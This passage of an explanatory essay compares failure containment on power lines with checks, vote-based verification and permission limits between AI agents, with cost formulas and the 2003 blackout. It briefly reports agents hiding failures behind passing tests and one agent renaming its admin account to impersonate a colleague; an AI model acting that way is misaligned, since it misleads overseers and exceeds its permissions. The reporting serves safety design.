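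An average can also hide whether the losses come close together. If the six missed dates are scattered over a year, the pump maker can absorb them. But an agent that misreads one supplier's form will probably misread it on every order, and a gate that accepts the first wrong date caused by that misreading will probably accept the rest. All six could then fall in the same month and stop the same assembly line.

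## Strengthening every part, or letting the link break

Reinforced towers and gates concentrate protection at a few points. A utility could instead make every tower somewhat stronger, or hang the wires from parts that release them before the tower falls.

The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) listed all three methods in the 1991 edition of Manual 74, its guide to loads on power lines, which EPRI summarises. The fourth edition is *Guidelines for Electrical Transmission Line Structural Loading* (2020). ASCE planned to turn the manual into a formal standard in 2026, according to T&D World's *A Bright Future for Overhead Power Line Structures*. T&D World's *Understanding Wind Load Design for Power Lines* (2025) reported that the standard, which a committee was still drafting, would address failure containment.

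### Making every tower stronger

Under the 1991 rule for strengthening every tower, the designer applies the steady load that remains after a wire breaks to about a third of the points where conductors hang, or to one or both shield wires. On a line with three conductors, a third means one broken conductor. A tower that meets this rule might not survive the fall of its neighbour.

It might not survive the sudden peak after a single break either. That peak can exceed 2.2 times the wire's installed tension, according to ASCE's *Evolving Approaches to Wind, Ice and Longitudinal Loads on Power Line Structures*, a recorded course for engineers.

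Naouali and colleagues also varied the strength of the steel poles in their simulation of a 17-span line with every wire broken at one end. They assigned a strength of 1 to a pole that could just withstand the peak load next to the break, and repeated the simulation with weaker poles, down to 0.1.

The number of affected poles rose quickly as strength fell below 0.4. A line of 0.4 poles would still lose the ones nearest the break, but it would avoid the worst of the damage for much less than the price of full strength. The pole diameters in the study allow a rough estimate of the steel needed. With the same wall thickness, a pole needs a diameter of 380 millimetres for a strength of 0.1, 740 for 0.4 and 1,150 for 1. Going from 0.1 to 0.4 roughly doubles the steel in each pole, and going from 0.4 to 1 adds another 56 per cent.

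Ice weakens the case for a moderate strength. The number of affected poles increased significantly when the researchers raised the tension in the conductor from 25 per cent of its breaking strength to as much as 60 per cent, as a coat of ice would, so the designer has to decide which weather to prepare for.

The 0.4 threshold applies to one design of line. In their simulation, Naouali and colleagues counted a pole as affected once its steel reached the stress at which it starts to bend permanently, so some of these poles might have stayed up. The model also leaves out what happens when a pole falls and its wires go slack, so it can't simulate the later stages of a collapse.

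Strengthening every tower can stop a collapse after a few towers, wherever it begins, instead of at the end of a section. This can be combined with specially reinforced towers, and the IEC proposed both in its 2003 standard.

### Letting go of the wire

A release clamp limits the pull that reaches the tower. Engineers were trying sliding clamps as early as 1910, according to Peabody. *Releasing clamp*, an early US patent, describes one that normally grips the cable firmly. Under an abnormal pull, it lets the cable slip until the forces on it even out, then grips again.

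Other devices drop the wire completely. Peabody's patent *Longitudinal load limiting devices for transmission lines and the like* (2010) describes a mechanical fuse of this kind. The insulator hangs from a small axle that rests on two ledges, and a pin stops the axle from moving along the line. If the wire pulls too hard in that direction, the pin breaks, the axle slides off the ledges and the wire falls away from the tower. Crews then have to rehang the wire but not rebuild the tower.

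The pin must break before the tower does, but hold under ordinary imbalances, such as ice on one span and none on the next. Manual 74 requires a release device to work consistently in any environmental condition, but freezing rain can jam the mechanism. The weight of an iced wire also presses the axle harder against the ledges, and the added friction raises the pull needed for release. Peabody's design has a cover to keep ice out and optional wheels to reduce the friction.

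Ice can also set off a device when no wire has broken. Some devices hold on to the wire and absorb energy by stretching or uncoiling. According to Peabody's patent, several earlier models respond to the total load, including the wire's weight. A heavy coat of ice can therefore trigger them even if it is equal on both sides of the tower, leaving the tower unprotected if a wire later breaks.

Engineers have tested only a few of these devices at full scale. In 1926, Healy and Wright found that sliding clamps reduced the peak load when a conductor weighted to represent ice broke. In French railway tests reported in 1948, a mast survived with bendable links in its crossarms but failed without them. The American firm ANCO successfully tested a pair of steel discs that uncoiled under load, but Peabody notes that the device did not succeed commercially.

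These results are good evidence that a device can reduce the load on a tower during a test, but they don't show how reliably it will release after decades of weather. Utilities have accordingly taken different approaches. *Load control devices on overhead transmission lines* (2000), from CIGRE, the international council of power-grid engineers, reports that some use such devices while others build strong towers at frequent intervals.

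### A pole that bends

Matt Rouse, an engineer at Iowa State University, and his student Casey Faber designed a pole that gives way while still holding the wire. It has a hinge near the base with a metal plate on either side. Under an extreme load, the plates stretch and buckle, the hinge turns, and the pole leans, which shifts some of the load to the neighbouring poles. Cables inside the pole tighten and keep it from falling over. Afterwards, a crew replaces the plates and keeps the pole.

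Rouse and Faber say that the pole would be cheaper than existing ones, that crews could raise it without a crane, and that utilities could stop building expensive dead-end structures. Faber tested a scale model in the laboratory for his master's thesis, and it met the main design objectives. He concluded that the design could confine damage to a few structures. The result is promising, but a laboratory model can't show how a whole line would behave.

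Load sharing also depends on the neighbouring poles having strength to spare. They probably do when a single wire breaks on a calm day. But in an ice storm they are loaded with ice too, so a leaning pole may pass its load to poles that are already close to their limit.

### A million steps without an error

Checking every step is the equivalent, among agents, of strengthening every tower. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, language models working alone had a high success rate only up to five or six disks.

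MAKER gives each move to a separate agent. Each agent receives the general method, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns its move and the new position. The next agent starts from that position, so one wrong answer could spoil everything after it.

To prevent this, the software asks the model for the same move several times and counts identical answers as votes. It accepts an answer once it is *k* votes ahead of every other. Let *p* be the chance that one answer is right. In the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with one another, and the right answer then wins with probability

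1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

The chance of completing *s* steps without an error is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power *s*. For answers of normal length, the model made an error roughly once in a thousand moves. At that rate, it has practically no chance of getting a million moves right without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35 per cent, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model, and it solved the puzzle without a mistake.

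The expected number of calls to the model is about

s × k ÷ (v × (2p − 1))

where *v* is the share of answers that pass basic checks on length and format. Multiplying by the price of one call gives the total cost. If nearly all answers pass, MAKER needs about 3.2 million calls, or three per move. Longer tasks need only slightly larger leads. At the same error rate, a task 100 times as long would need a lead of four votes for a 95 per cent chance of success.

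The method depends on very small steps. By the researchers' formula, with an error rate of 1 per cent, giving each agent 100 moves at a time would about double the total cost. Giving each one 1,000 moves would multiply it by about 17,000, because an agent would hardly ever get the whole sequence right and the votes would seldom match.

MAKER also discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, without trying to repair them. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten. Such answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. But it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which matters more for a vote than the average does.

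Some shared errors remained. One move took 18 rounds of voting. In both wrong answers the paper prints for that move, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one.

### Which tasks can be split this way

Voting works only if each step is small enough that the right answer is likely and no wrong answer is more likely. Otherwise it makes errors more likely. With two possible answers, if a single answer is right 40 per cent of the time, an answer that wins by three votes is right only 23 per cent of the time.

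The Towers of Hanoi suits the method unusually well because every agent receives a correct strategy, a few lines of text describe the whole situation, and identical answers are easy to count. Copying figures from thousands of invoices into a ledger is similar. Drafting a business plan is different because nobody knows the steps in advance and two good answers may have no sentence in common. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish between execution, which they tested, and insight, which they mostly left for later work.

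In a preliminary experiment, agents decided for themselves how to split up a multiplication problem, with votes on the splits as well as the answers. The system solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with two six-digit numbers. This extends the method beyond a fixed list of steps, though multiplication still has one right answer. Where an ordinary program can solve a problem exactly, as it can with multiplication or the Towers of Hanoi, it takes less computation than a vote.

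Voting would help the pump maker if the supplier's agent misread the shipping record only occasionally, because most of several fresh readings would then give 28 May. If a misleading label caused the mistake, most readings would give 14 May and the vote would confirm the error. A vote among copies of the planning agent would be useless, since they would all work from the same message.

The voters also need to answer separately. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) finds that MAKER's structure matches the paper's mathematical theory of reliable agent networks. But the theory doesn't cover debates between agents, whose messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong. An agent that reads the other votes before casting its own may adopt their error.

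Checks at every step can be useful even if each one misses many errors, just as poles with a strength of 0.4 can limit a collapse. If each agent in a chain independently caught half the errors that reached it, about one error in a thousand would survive ten handoffs. Shared blind spots would weaken this protection, as they do for gates.

### Links that open or carry less

The closest equivalent to a release clamp is a limit on what an agent may send, spend or do. The clamp responds to the pull on the wire, whatever caused it, and the limit can likewise be applied without judging whether a message is true. The table shows what triggers each control and what that control would do about the wrong delivery date for the motors.

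| Control | What trips it | Effect on the 14 May error |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Too many errors, or an unusual volume of messages | None |
| Rate limit | Too many actions in a given time | None, unless the plan needs many orders at once |
| Spending limit | A purchase or total above a set amount | The date passes, but the loss has a ceiling |
| Fixed message format | A missing or invalid field | None, because 14 May is a valid date |
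| Narrow permission | An action outside the agent's permitted list | Blocks the crew booking if the agent may buy only parts |
| Expiring permission | The end of the permitted period | Blocks only orders placed after that time |

A control that monitors only errors or volume doesn't catch a well-written false claim. Checking that stored data is intact doesn't help either, because an intact item can still be wrong, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out.

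The same paper cites a simulated vending business in which every model tested had some runs that went off course. The causes included misreading delivery schedules, forgetting orders and getting stuck in loops. A circuit breaker could detect an agent repeating the same action hundreds of times, but an agent acting on a misread schedule would appear to be operating normally.

An agent may also hide an error that would have tripped the breaker. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) warns that agents working on software can conceal a failure behind passing tests. It recommends studying agents on impossible tasks, where any report of success must be false. An operator whose breaker counts reported failures could use such tasks to test whether agents report them.

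### Limiting the damage without finding the error

Spending limits and narrow permissions are more useful against a false date because they restrict what an agent can do with it. In the earlier example, with invented figures, each wrong date cost the pump maker $5,000. If the ordering agent could commit only $1,500 to a schedule before the motors arrived, the loss would be at most that amount, whether the error came from a misread field, a software bug or a dishonest supplier.

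The limit would also delay legitimate orders above $1,500. As with the pin in a release clamp, the setting has to be high enough for ordinary business and low enough to prevent serious damage. A busy season could trip a volume limit even if every order was correct, just as balanced ice can set off an energy absorber. An operator who then raised the limit permanently would lose much of its protection.

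One run described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* shows where permissions help. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some software. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. None of these steps was a familiar kind of model error. A permission that excluded changes to user accounts would have blocked the renaming, and a time limit would have shortened the wait, but neither would have helped the agent find the software.

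Permissions that expire guard against a different danger, that an agent will act on an old error. A wrong date may sit in a shared calendar for weeks before an agent uses it. If the agent's authority to buy parts for that schedule has expired by then, the agent has to request it again, which gives somebody a chance to check the date. Expiry doesn't help if the agent places the order within minutes of receiving the schedule.

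### After the link opens

A fallen wire is obviously out of service, but an interrupted chain of agents may still produce what looks like a finished result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents with a central coordinator. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinator, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A breaker between the pump maker's agents should therefore leave the schedule visibly incomplete, so that the next agent can't mistake a default value for a confirmed date.

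Restarting is also risky. If a breaker interrupts the ordering agent during a purchase, the agent may place the order again when it resumes. Ordinary software attaches a key to each request so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat. But an agent's model writes the request again from scratch, possibly with different wording or contents, so a key based on the original may no longer match.

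Returning an agent to an earlier state often isn't enough to repair the damage. It would have been enough in 35 of the study's 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Restoring an earlier state also can't reverse a payment that has already gone through.

### What each method costs

Strengthening every tower on a power line adds steel costs at each one, while using reinforced towers limits the extra cost to a few. If one tower in ten would be reinforced, strengthening all ten is cheaper only if the extra cost per tower is less than a tenth of the extra cost of a reinforced tower. A utility might still pay more for uniform strength, because a shorter collapse is cheaper to repair. Release devices need less steel, but the utility has to install and maintain them on many towers, and crews have to reattach wires after a release.

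| Method | Main cost on a power line | Main cost among agents |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen every part | More steel in every tower | Repeated work at every step, about three calls per move in MAKER |
| Put strong points at intervals | A few expensive towers, and the loss of a section | Checks at the gates, and work to redo since the last gate |
| Let the link open or carry less | Devices to maintain and wires to rehang | Little computation, but delayed work and staff time |

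The computation needed to check agents can depend more on the kind of check than on the number of checks. Xie and colleagues' claim-tracking layer used far more tokens than an unprotected run, whereas Singh and Pawar's lookup program needed no language model.

Utilities space out reinforced towers because each one is expensive. When a program can quickly check a claim against a reliable source, the pump maker has little reason to skip that check at any handoff. Phoning the carrier takes much longer, so it makes sense to save the call for the last step before the company spends money.

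## How far apart to put the strong points

Reinforcing more towers costs more in steel but shortens the stretch of line lost in each collapse. A utility can find the cheapest spacing with a short calculation. Much the same calculation applies to gates between agents, and computer engineers have used a version of it since the 1970s to decide how often a program should save its work.

### The cheapest spacing on a power line

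Suppose a utility reinforces every *n*th tower, at an extra yearly cost of *K* each. Shared among the *n* towers of a section, that comes to K/n per tower. Let *q* be the yearly chance that a given tower starts a collapse, and *c* the loss for each tower that falls. (Dikshit and colleagues used *q* for something else, the chance that a tower fails when its neighbour has.) If a collapse always takes the whole section, it costs c × n, so the expected yearly loss per tower is q × c × n. The total yearly cost per tower is

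K/n + qcn

Longer sections reduce the spending on reinforced towers and increase the losses from collapses. The total is lowest where the two amounts are equal, which gives

n = √(K ÷ (qc))

Suppose, with invented figures, that a reinforced tower costs an extra $4,000 a year, one tower in 5,000 starts a collapse each year (*q* = 0.0002), and each fallen tower costs $200,000. Then *n* = √(4,000 ÷ (0.0002 × 200,000)) = 10.

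| Towers per section | Reinforced towers, per tower per year | Expected losses, per tower per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $800 | $200 | $1,000 |
| 10 | $400 | $400 | $800 |
| 20 | $200 | $800 | $1,000 |
| 40 | $100 | $1,600 | $1,700 |

Sections half or twice the best length cost only 25 per cent more, which helps because nobody knows *q* precisely. If the true value were four times the estimate, the best section would have five towers instead of ten.

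The answer matches the IEC's old rule, which put a reinforced support at every tenth position, only because of the figures chosen. Nebraska based its interval on how much line its crews could rebuild in a week, a method that limits the largest loss instead of minimising the average cost.

The formula assumes that a collapse brings down the whole section, which is reasonable for a line under heavy ice. The assumption is wrong for a line on which a fallen tower brings down its neighbour only 15 per cent of the time, as in Dikshit and colleagues' model. The average collapse on such a line brings down about 1.4 towers, counting both directions. With the invented costs, that line would lose about $54 per tower per year with no reinforced towers, while reinforcing every tenth tower would cost $400.

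Rathbone presented a more flexible cost-benefit method to New Zealand line designers in May 2026. It multiplies the chance of a first failure by the expected number of failed spans and the cost per span. If the failure is certain to spread to the end of the section, the result equals the qcn above. In the detailed version, each pole has its own chance of passing the failure on, and each span has its own cost. The chance of a first failure depends on falling trees, vehicles and the condition of the pole. The cost includes repairs, harm to the surroundings and electricity customers don't receive.

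Rathbone concluded that designers should, where practical, use stop structures to isolate the stretches where a failure is most likely or most harmful, such as unstable land, roadsides where vehicles hit poles, and river or rail crossings. This fits the square-root formula. If the poles along a busy road are four times as likely to start a collapse, the sections there should be half as long. Rathbone's team built a prototype tool for these calculations, but his slides contain no worked figures, so we can't tell from them how much money uneven spacing saves.

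### The same calculation for agents

For agents, let *V* be the cost of a check at a gate, *p* the chance of an error at each step, and *r* the cost of redoing a step. If the gate finds an error, the agents return to the last checked state and redo all *n* steps since then. A section contains an error with a probability of about p × n, and redoing it costs r × n. The extra cost per step is therefore V/n + prn, and the cheapest interval is

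n = √(V ÷ (pr))

Suppose that a check takes as much work as nine steps, that redoing a step takes as much work as doing it the first time, and that one step in 100 goes wrong. With these invented figures, the best interval between checks is √(9 ÷ 0.01), or 30 steps.

How often to check depends heavily on what each check costs. A database lookup that costs a hundredth as much as a step should run after every step. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that having language models check a single output could make it cost up to 53 times as much as an unchecked one. At that cost and the same error rate, the formula gives an interval of about 72 steps.

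It slightly overestimates the best interval, because a section can fail again when the agents redo it. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived an exact version for independent errors and a check that never makes a mistake. With *r* set to 1, the average cost per step, including the work itself, is

(1 + V/n) ÷ (1 − p)^n

and the best interval is

n = ½ × (√(V² + 4V/β) − V), where β = −ln(1 − p)

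For the example, this gives about 26 steps instead of 30.

| Steps between checks | Chance that a section fails its check | Average cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10.10 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.10 |
| 26 | 23% | 1.75 |
| 30 | 26% | 1.76 |
| 60 | 45% | 2.10 |
| 100 | 63% | 2.98 |

Spacing the checks by the simple formula costs less than 1 per cent more than using the exact answer. Checking every step would cost nearly six times as much, and checking once every 100 steps 70 per cent more.

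Zhao and colleagues tested the exact formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps. The model got about 4.9 per cent of steps wrong. For checks costing 1, 4 and 16 times as much as a step, the researchers predicted that the cheapest of several intervals would be 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively. Measurements on new problems confirmed all three predictions. In a further test, they chose in advance to check every four steps. This was the cheapest policy that met their reliability target, and one of 100 chains failed, compared with 49 of 100 in a separate set without checks.

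These results support the formula under favourable conditions. The checker was an ordinary program that never made a mistake, and the researchers set its price themselves. Few businesses have such a checker for a delivery schedule.

### Saving a program's work

The calculation for agents has a well-tested relative in computing. Long-running programs save a copy of their state, called a checkpoint, so that they can restart from it after a crash. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, showed that the best interval is about

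√(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

He applied this to an IBM mainframe installation he knew. Each save took 15 seconds and failures came about 14.7 hours apart, so the program should save every 21 minutes.

Young's formula has a 2 under the square root that the formula for agents lacks. A crash stops a program immediately, on average about halfway between two saves, so the program loses about half an interval of work. An agent's error doesn't stop the work, so the agents finish the section, the gate rejects it, and they redo all of it. If they could find the exact step that went wrong and keep the work before it, they would redo only half the section on average, and the best interval in the example would rise from 30 steps to about 42.

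*A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) found that Young's approximation fails when crashes are frequent. If a save takes five minutes and the system crashes every 15 minutes on average, Young's formula gives about 12 minutes between saves, while Daly's more accurate one gives 9. Daly also found that the time needed to restart doesn't affect the best interval, because the program loses that time after every crash, however often it saves.

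Companies that train language models still use these formulas. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a training run on 504 processors. The operators at first saved about a third as often as the formula recommended, then shortened the interval to 81.5 minutes, 1.4 times the recommended length. Saving and lost work then took up 1.82 per cent of the time, against a theoretical minimum of 1.72 per cent, so a moderate error in the spacing added little overhead, as with the towers.

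### Errors that nobody notices

Young assumed that operators notice a failure almost as soon as it happens. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) covers silent errors, such as a flipped bit in memory. The program keeps running until it uses the corrupted data or runs a check. By then it may have saved the error in its latest checkpoint, so restarting from that checkpoint would restore the error too. The same problem occurs when an agent misreads a delivery date and saves it in its notes.

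Keeping older checkpoints helps only if at least one of them predates the error. Aupy and colleagues modelled a large computer that had an error every 8.8 hours on average, took about 18 minutes to detect it, and kept three checkpoints. If each save took ten minutes, the most efficient interval between saves was about 100 minutes, and the risk that a ten-day job would be left with no good checkpoint was about 1 in 2,600. If each save took one minute, the most efficient interval fell below 35 minutes, but the risk rose to about one half because the three checkpoints covered a much shorter period.

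Aupy and colleagues avoid this problem by running a check just before a save, so there is always a checkpoint known to be good. If saving is much faster than checking, the program can also save several times between checks. When a check fails, it works back through the unchecked saves until it finds a good one. In one example, a save took 6 seconds and a check took 100, and the best pattern was three saves for each check. The benefit was small because checking still accounted for most of the overhead. Agents are probably in a similar position, since storing their text takes little effort compared with having a model or a person review it.

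The best spacing also depends on how long a check takes. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) finds that if detecting an error takes longer than the usual best interval, the interval should be slightly longer than the detection time. Aupy and colleagues found no such effect when the system can keep every checkpoint and identify the last good one. It is therefore worthwhile for the pump maker to keep old schedules if the carrier takes a day to confirm a date.

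### When a gate misses an error

The formulas for agents assume that the gate catches every error. If it misses one, the error continues into the next section, much as a collapse does when a reinforced tower fails.

If each reinforced tower in the earlier example independently fails to hold one time in ten, the expected loss from a collapse rises by 22 per cent and the best spacing falls from ten towers to nine. For agents, if each gate independently misses 30 per cent of the errors that reach it, the agents redo 1.4 sections per error on average and the best interval falls from 30 steps to 25.

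Independent misses therefore change the spacing only a little. If all the gates miss the same errors, placing them closer together just adds cost.

A missed error also spoils the saved state the agents would return to, just as a silent error spoils a checkpoint. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes how an agent can choose among its saved states. The agent picks the latest state without the obstacle that caused the failure, which keeps the most good work. It goes further back only if the record shows that the mistake came earlier. The method still depends on recognising the mistake in the record.

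Cheap, imperfect checks can be useful alongside expensive ones. Zhao and colleagues calculated the cost of a chain in which each step had a 5 per cent chance of error. Their cheap check accepted 1 per cent of wrong results and rejected 5 per cent of right ones. The average cost per step was 1.41 with one cheap check at every step and a perfect check every 51 steps. Using only perfect checks, about every five steps, cost 1.81. Using only cheap checks cost 1.63, because each step needed two to keep the chance of a wrong final result below 5 per cent. The combination resembles a power line with moderately strong towers throughout and a reinforced one at the end of each section.

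### When checking or correcting takes longer

Some checks take more work when there is more to read. If a reviewer has to read every step and the work is proportional to the number of steps, checking less often saves no work, and Zhao and colleagues' formula gives an interval of one step. If each check takes as much work as nine steps, plus one more for every step reviewed, the best interval in the example falls from 26 steps to 19.

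An error may also become harder to correct the longer it is left. Xie and colleagues tested this by intervening in a team of software agents at different times and counting the "polluted rounds" of work that had built up around an error. The count was 1.0 when they intervened at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. They interpreted the increase as growing resistance to correction, because later work depends on the wrong premise.

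The numbers support a weaker conclusion, that a longer delay leaves more material to redo, which the square-root formula already assumes. They measure how much bad material the agents produced before the intervention, not how hard it was to correct. The count also rose more slowly between steps 4 and 6 than between steps 2 and 4, so there is no sign that the amount of rework grows faster as the delay lengthens.

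If the work of correcting a section did grow faster than its length, the gates would need to be closer together. Suppose, for illustration, that correcting a section of n steps takes n²/10 units of work. A section of ten steps would still take ten units, but a section of 30 would take 90. With the same check and error rate, the simple calculation then gives an interval of 17 steps instead of 30.

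Recovering from a failure can also take less work than the formula assumes. *Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) describes a computer redoing only the tasks that depend on the failed one, and leaves open whether the Young and Daly formulas still apply. If the pump maker's agents record which entries came from the supplier's date, they can correct those and keep the rest of the schedule.

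### Experiments on where to put the checks

Agents' steps differ from one another far more than towers do. Even in Zhao and colleagues' simple arithmetic, error rates varied sharply between points in the chain. Several recent studies have therefore tried to decide individually where to put each check.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model for choosing when a person should review an agent's work. Each step can have its own error rate, review time and redo time. The calculation works backwards from the last step, finding the best next check from each position. In a five-step example, the first two steps are the least reliable. Once the person has approved step 1, the best plan is to check steps 2 and 3 separately and then review the last two together.

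Zhou and colleagues tested their method with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents shopping online, editing images and playing a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the planned checks, 13.5 per cent less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. The planned checks cut the time by about 29 per cent when the error came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 per cent when it came late. Each review was also 38 per cent quicker on average, because people had fewer steps to consider.

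The study gives good evidence that some checks along the way are better than one at the end, at least when agents get between 7 and 12.5 per cent of their steps wrong, as the simulated agents did. The researchers did not test evenly spaced checks on people, so the result can't show how much choosing the positions carefully contributed.

Ro and colleagues made that comparison for automatic checks. They first introduced faults into more than 100 workflows and measured the effect on the final answer. Faults in the last step did the most damage, because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step were the next most damaging, followed by those in the middle. Steps that combined many inputs were also more vulnerable. Their system, Sherlock, therefore checks the last step, then the first, then the middle steps with the most inputs, until the budget runs out. With the same budget,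 it produced more accurate results than placing checks evenly or at random.

This is the most direct evidence against even spacing, but Ro and colleagues show the gain only in a chart, and their main model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They tested mathematics, programming and general reasoning tasks, where later steps had a fair chance of correcting earlier mistakes. Later steps have much less chance of correcting a mistake in a private delivery date, so a check in the middle of the pump maker's chain may help more than these results suggest.

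Positions can also depend on what happens during the work. *Belayer* (2026), a system for training agents, decides after each step whether to save the agent's environment. It compares the expected time spent redoing work with the delay that saving would cause. Saving adds little delay while the agent is waiting for the language model to respond, so the system saves during those pauses. A company could similarly run a check whenever enough unchecked work had built up to justify one.

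### Before a payment and at a hub

The square-root formula assumes that redoing the work repairs the damage, which isn't true of a payment or a deleted file. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) says that checks after a task can help with later learning but can't prevent harm during the task.

Suppose the pump maker's agents have a gate every 30 steps, and the ordering agent books the crew 12 steps after the last gate. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of error, there is an 11 per cent chance that something has gone wrong since that gate. If a wrong booking costs $5,000, the expected loss is about $570. At $9 a check, a reliable gate just before the booking is clearly worthwhile, and it would break even if a wrong booking cost only $80.

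The gate has to finish its check before the agent acts. Sherlock saves time by letting later steps run while a check is still running, and discards their work if the check fails. In one set of programming tasks, this cut the average time to a fully checked result by 48.7 per cent. The method is sensible for drafting a schedule but dangerous for paying a crew, because discarding the work doesn't return the money. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent appears to be, but they haven't tested this.

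Hubs are the other good reason to space the checks unevenly. In Xie and colleagues' tests, an error planted at the hub reached every agent, while one planted at a worker usually didn't spread. If a hub's mistake spoils a round of work by the hub and four workers, redoing the round takes five steps instead of one. With the other figures unchanged, the formula then gives a check every 13 rounds instead of every 30.

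Ro and colleagues found that the number of agents reading a step's output hardly affected how much damage a fault did to the final answer. This is compatible with Xie and colleagues' result, because they counted the agents that adopted the error, and a later step can remove an error that an agent has adopted. Ro and colleagues did find that having many inputs is a weakness, and a hub that collects the workers' results has many inputs. Both studies therefore support putting a gate at a hub that combines other agents' work before passing it on.

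The pump maker should place its first gates before purchases and bookings, and its next gates where the planning agent sends out dates that several other agents will use. Gates can be evenly spaced through the remaining long runs of similar, reversible steps, such as copying thousands of old invoices into a ledger, where no entry is much riskier than another.

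## Failures that go around the barrier: blackouts and shared services

Reinforced towers protect only the line they stand on. When a line goes out of service, the power it was carrying moves to other lines in the grid. If those lines overload, they switch off too. A failure can spread across a whole region this way, even if no tower falls.

### Three lines in parallel

A grid usually has several paths between power stations and customers. *Cascading failures in power grids* (Hines, Balasubramaniam and Cotilla Sanchez, 2009) explains that when one path drops out, current shifts almost instantly to the parallel ones. A relay monitors the current and voltage on each line, and if it detects a dangerous condition, it automatically opens circuit breakers that disconnect the line. Engineers call this tripping.

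Suppose, with invented figures, that three identical lines bring 240 megawatts (MW) to a city, and that each can safely carry 100 MW.

| Lines in service | Load on each line | Demand to cut to stay within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 MW | None |
| 2 | 120 MW | 40 MW |
| 1 | 240 MW | 140 MW |

When the first line trips, the other two are 20 per cent over their limit. If one of them trips, the last line carries 2.4 times its limit and soon trips too. A reinforced tower would not help, because even a short collapse on the first line would move its 80 MW to the others.

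The load on each surviving line rises with every loss, whereas in EPRI's formula the pull on each tower falls with distance from the break. Operators therefore need to disconnect much less customer demand if they act early. They need to cut 40 MW after the first trip, but 140 MW after the second.

They could also put less power on the lines from the start. If the total were 200 MW, any two lines could carry all of it. North American rules require this kind of margin so that the failure of one component doesn't interrupt service to customers. But two or more failures close together can still start a cascade.

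The lines in a real grid differ, and power divides among them according to how easily it flows along each one, not how much spare capacity each has. The next line to overload may be far from the first.

Disturbances in voltage and frequency spread as well. The generators on a grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the current. If demand exceeds generation, the frequency falls. Generators disconnect to prevent damage when frequency or voltage moves too far from normal, and each disconnection can worsen the disturbance.

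Small failures are a poor guide to the size of the largest ones. In *Cascading Failures*, Talukdar, Apt and colleagues examined records of 533 failures in North American generation and transmission from 1984 to 2000. A standard statistical curve fitted the smaller losses well, but for losses of 4,000 MW or more it gave a probability 325 times lower than a curve fitted to the large failures did.

### North America, August 2003

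On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, several power lines in northeast Ohio tripped after touching trees that the utility had not trimmed. For about an hour, the remaining lines carried more and more of the load. At 16:05:57, the major Sammis-Star line tripped too. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units had shut down and much of the northeastern United States and Ontario had lost power, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people and cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion.

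The Sammis-Star line had no short circuit when it tripped. Its relay divided the voltage by the current, because a low result normally indicates a short circuit. That afternoon an overload also produced a low result, because the voltage was low and the current was very high. The relay was using a setting called zone 3, which provides backup protection against faults well beyond the end of the line.

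Over the next five minutes, zone 3 relays and others set to work similarly tripped another thirteen important lines. All of these relays operated according to their settings. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force called them the "common mode of failure" that accelerated the spread.

Without those trips, each line might have stayed in service for another 20 to 30 minutes, until it grew hot enough to sag into something. One Ohio line had lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180 per cent of its normal load. In that time, operators might have recognised the problem and disconnected some customers.

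A relay sometimes acts on a false alarm, just as a gate sometimes blocks a correct message. If the pump maker's gate wrongly holds a delivery date, the result is usually a delay. But a relay that wrongly disconnects a line shifts the power to the next line, which makes another false alarm more likely.

After the western routes into Michigan and northern Ohio failed, power flowed along a longer path around Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from about 300 MW to 3,700 MW in roughly a second, and more lines and generators tripped.

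The disturbance weakened with distance, as a collapse of towers does. Dense networks of higher-voltage lines to the south and west also absorbed the swings in voltage and current. These networks were the grid's closest equivalent to a reinforced tower, although their strength came from sharing the load among many lines.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

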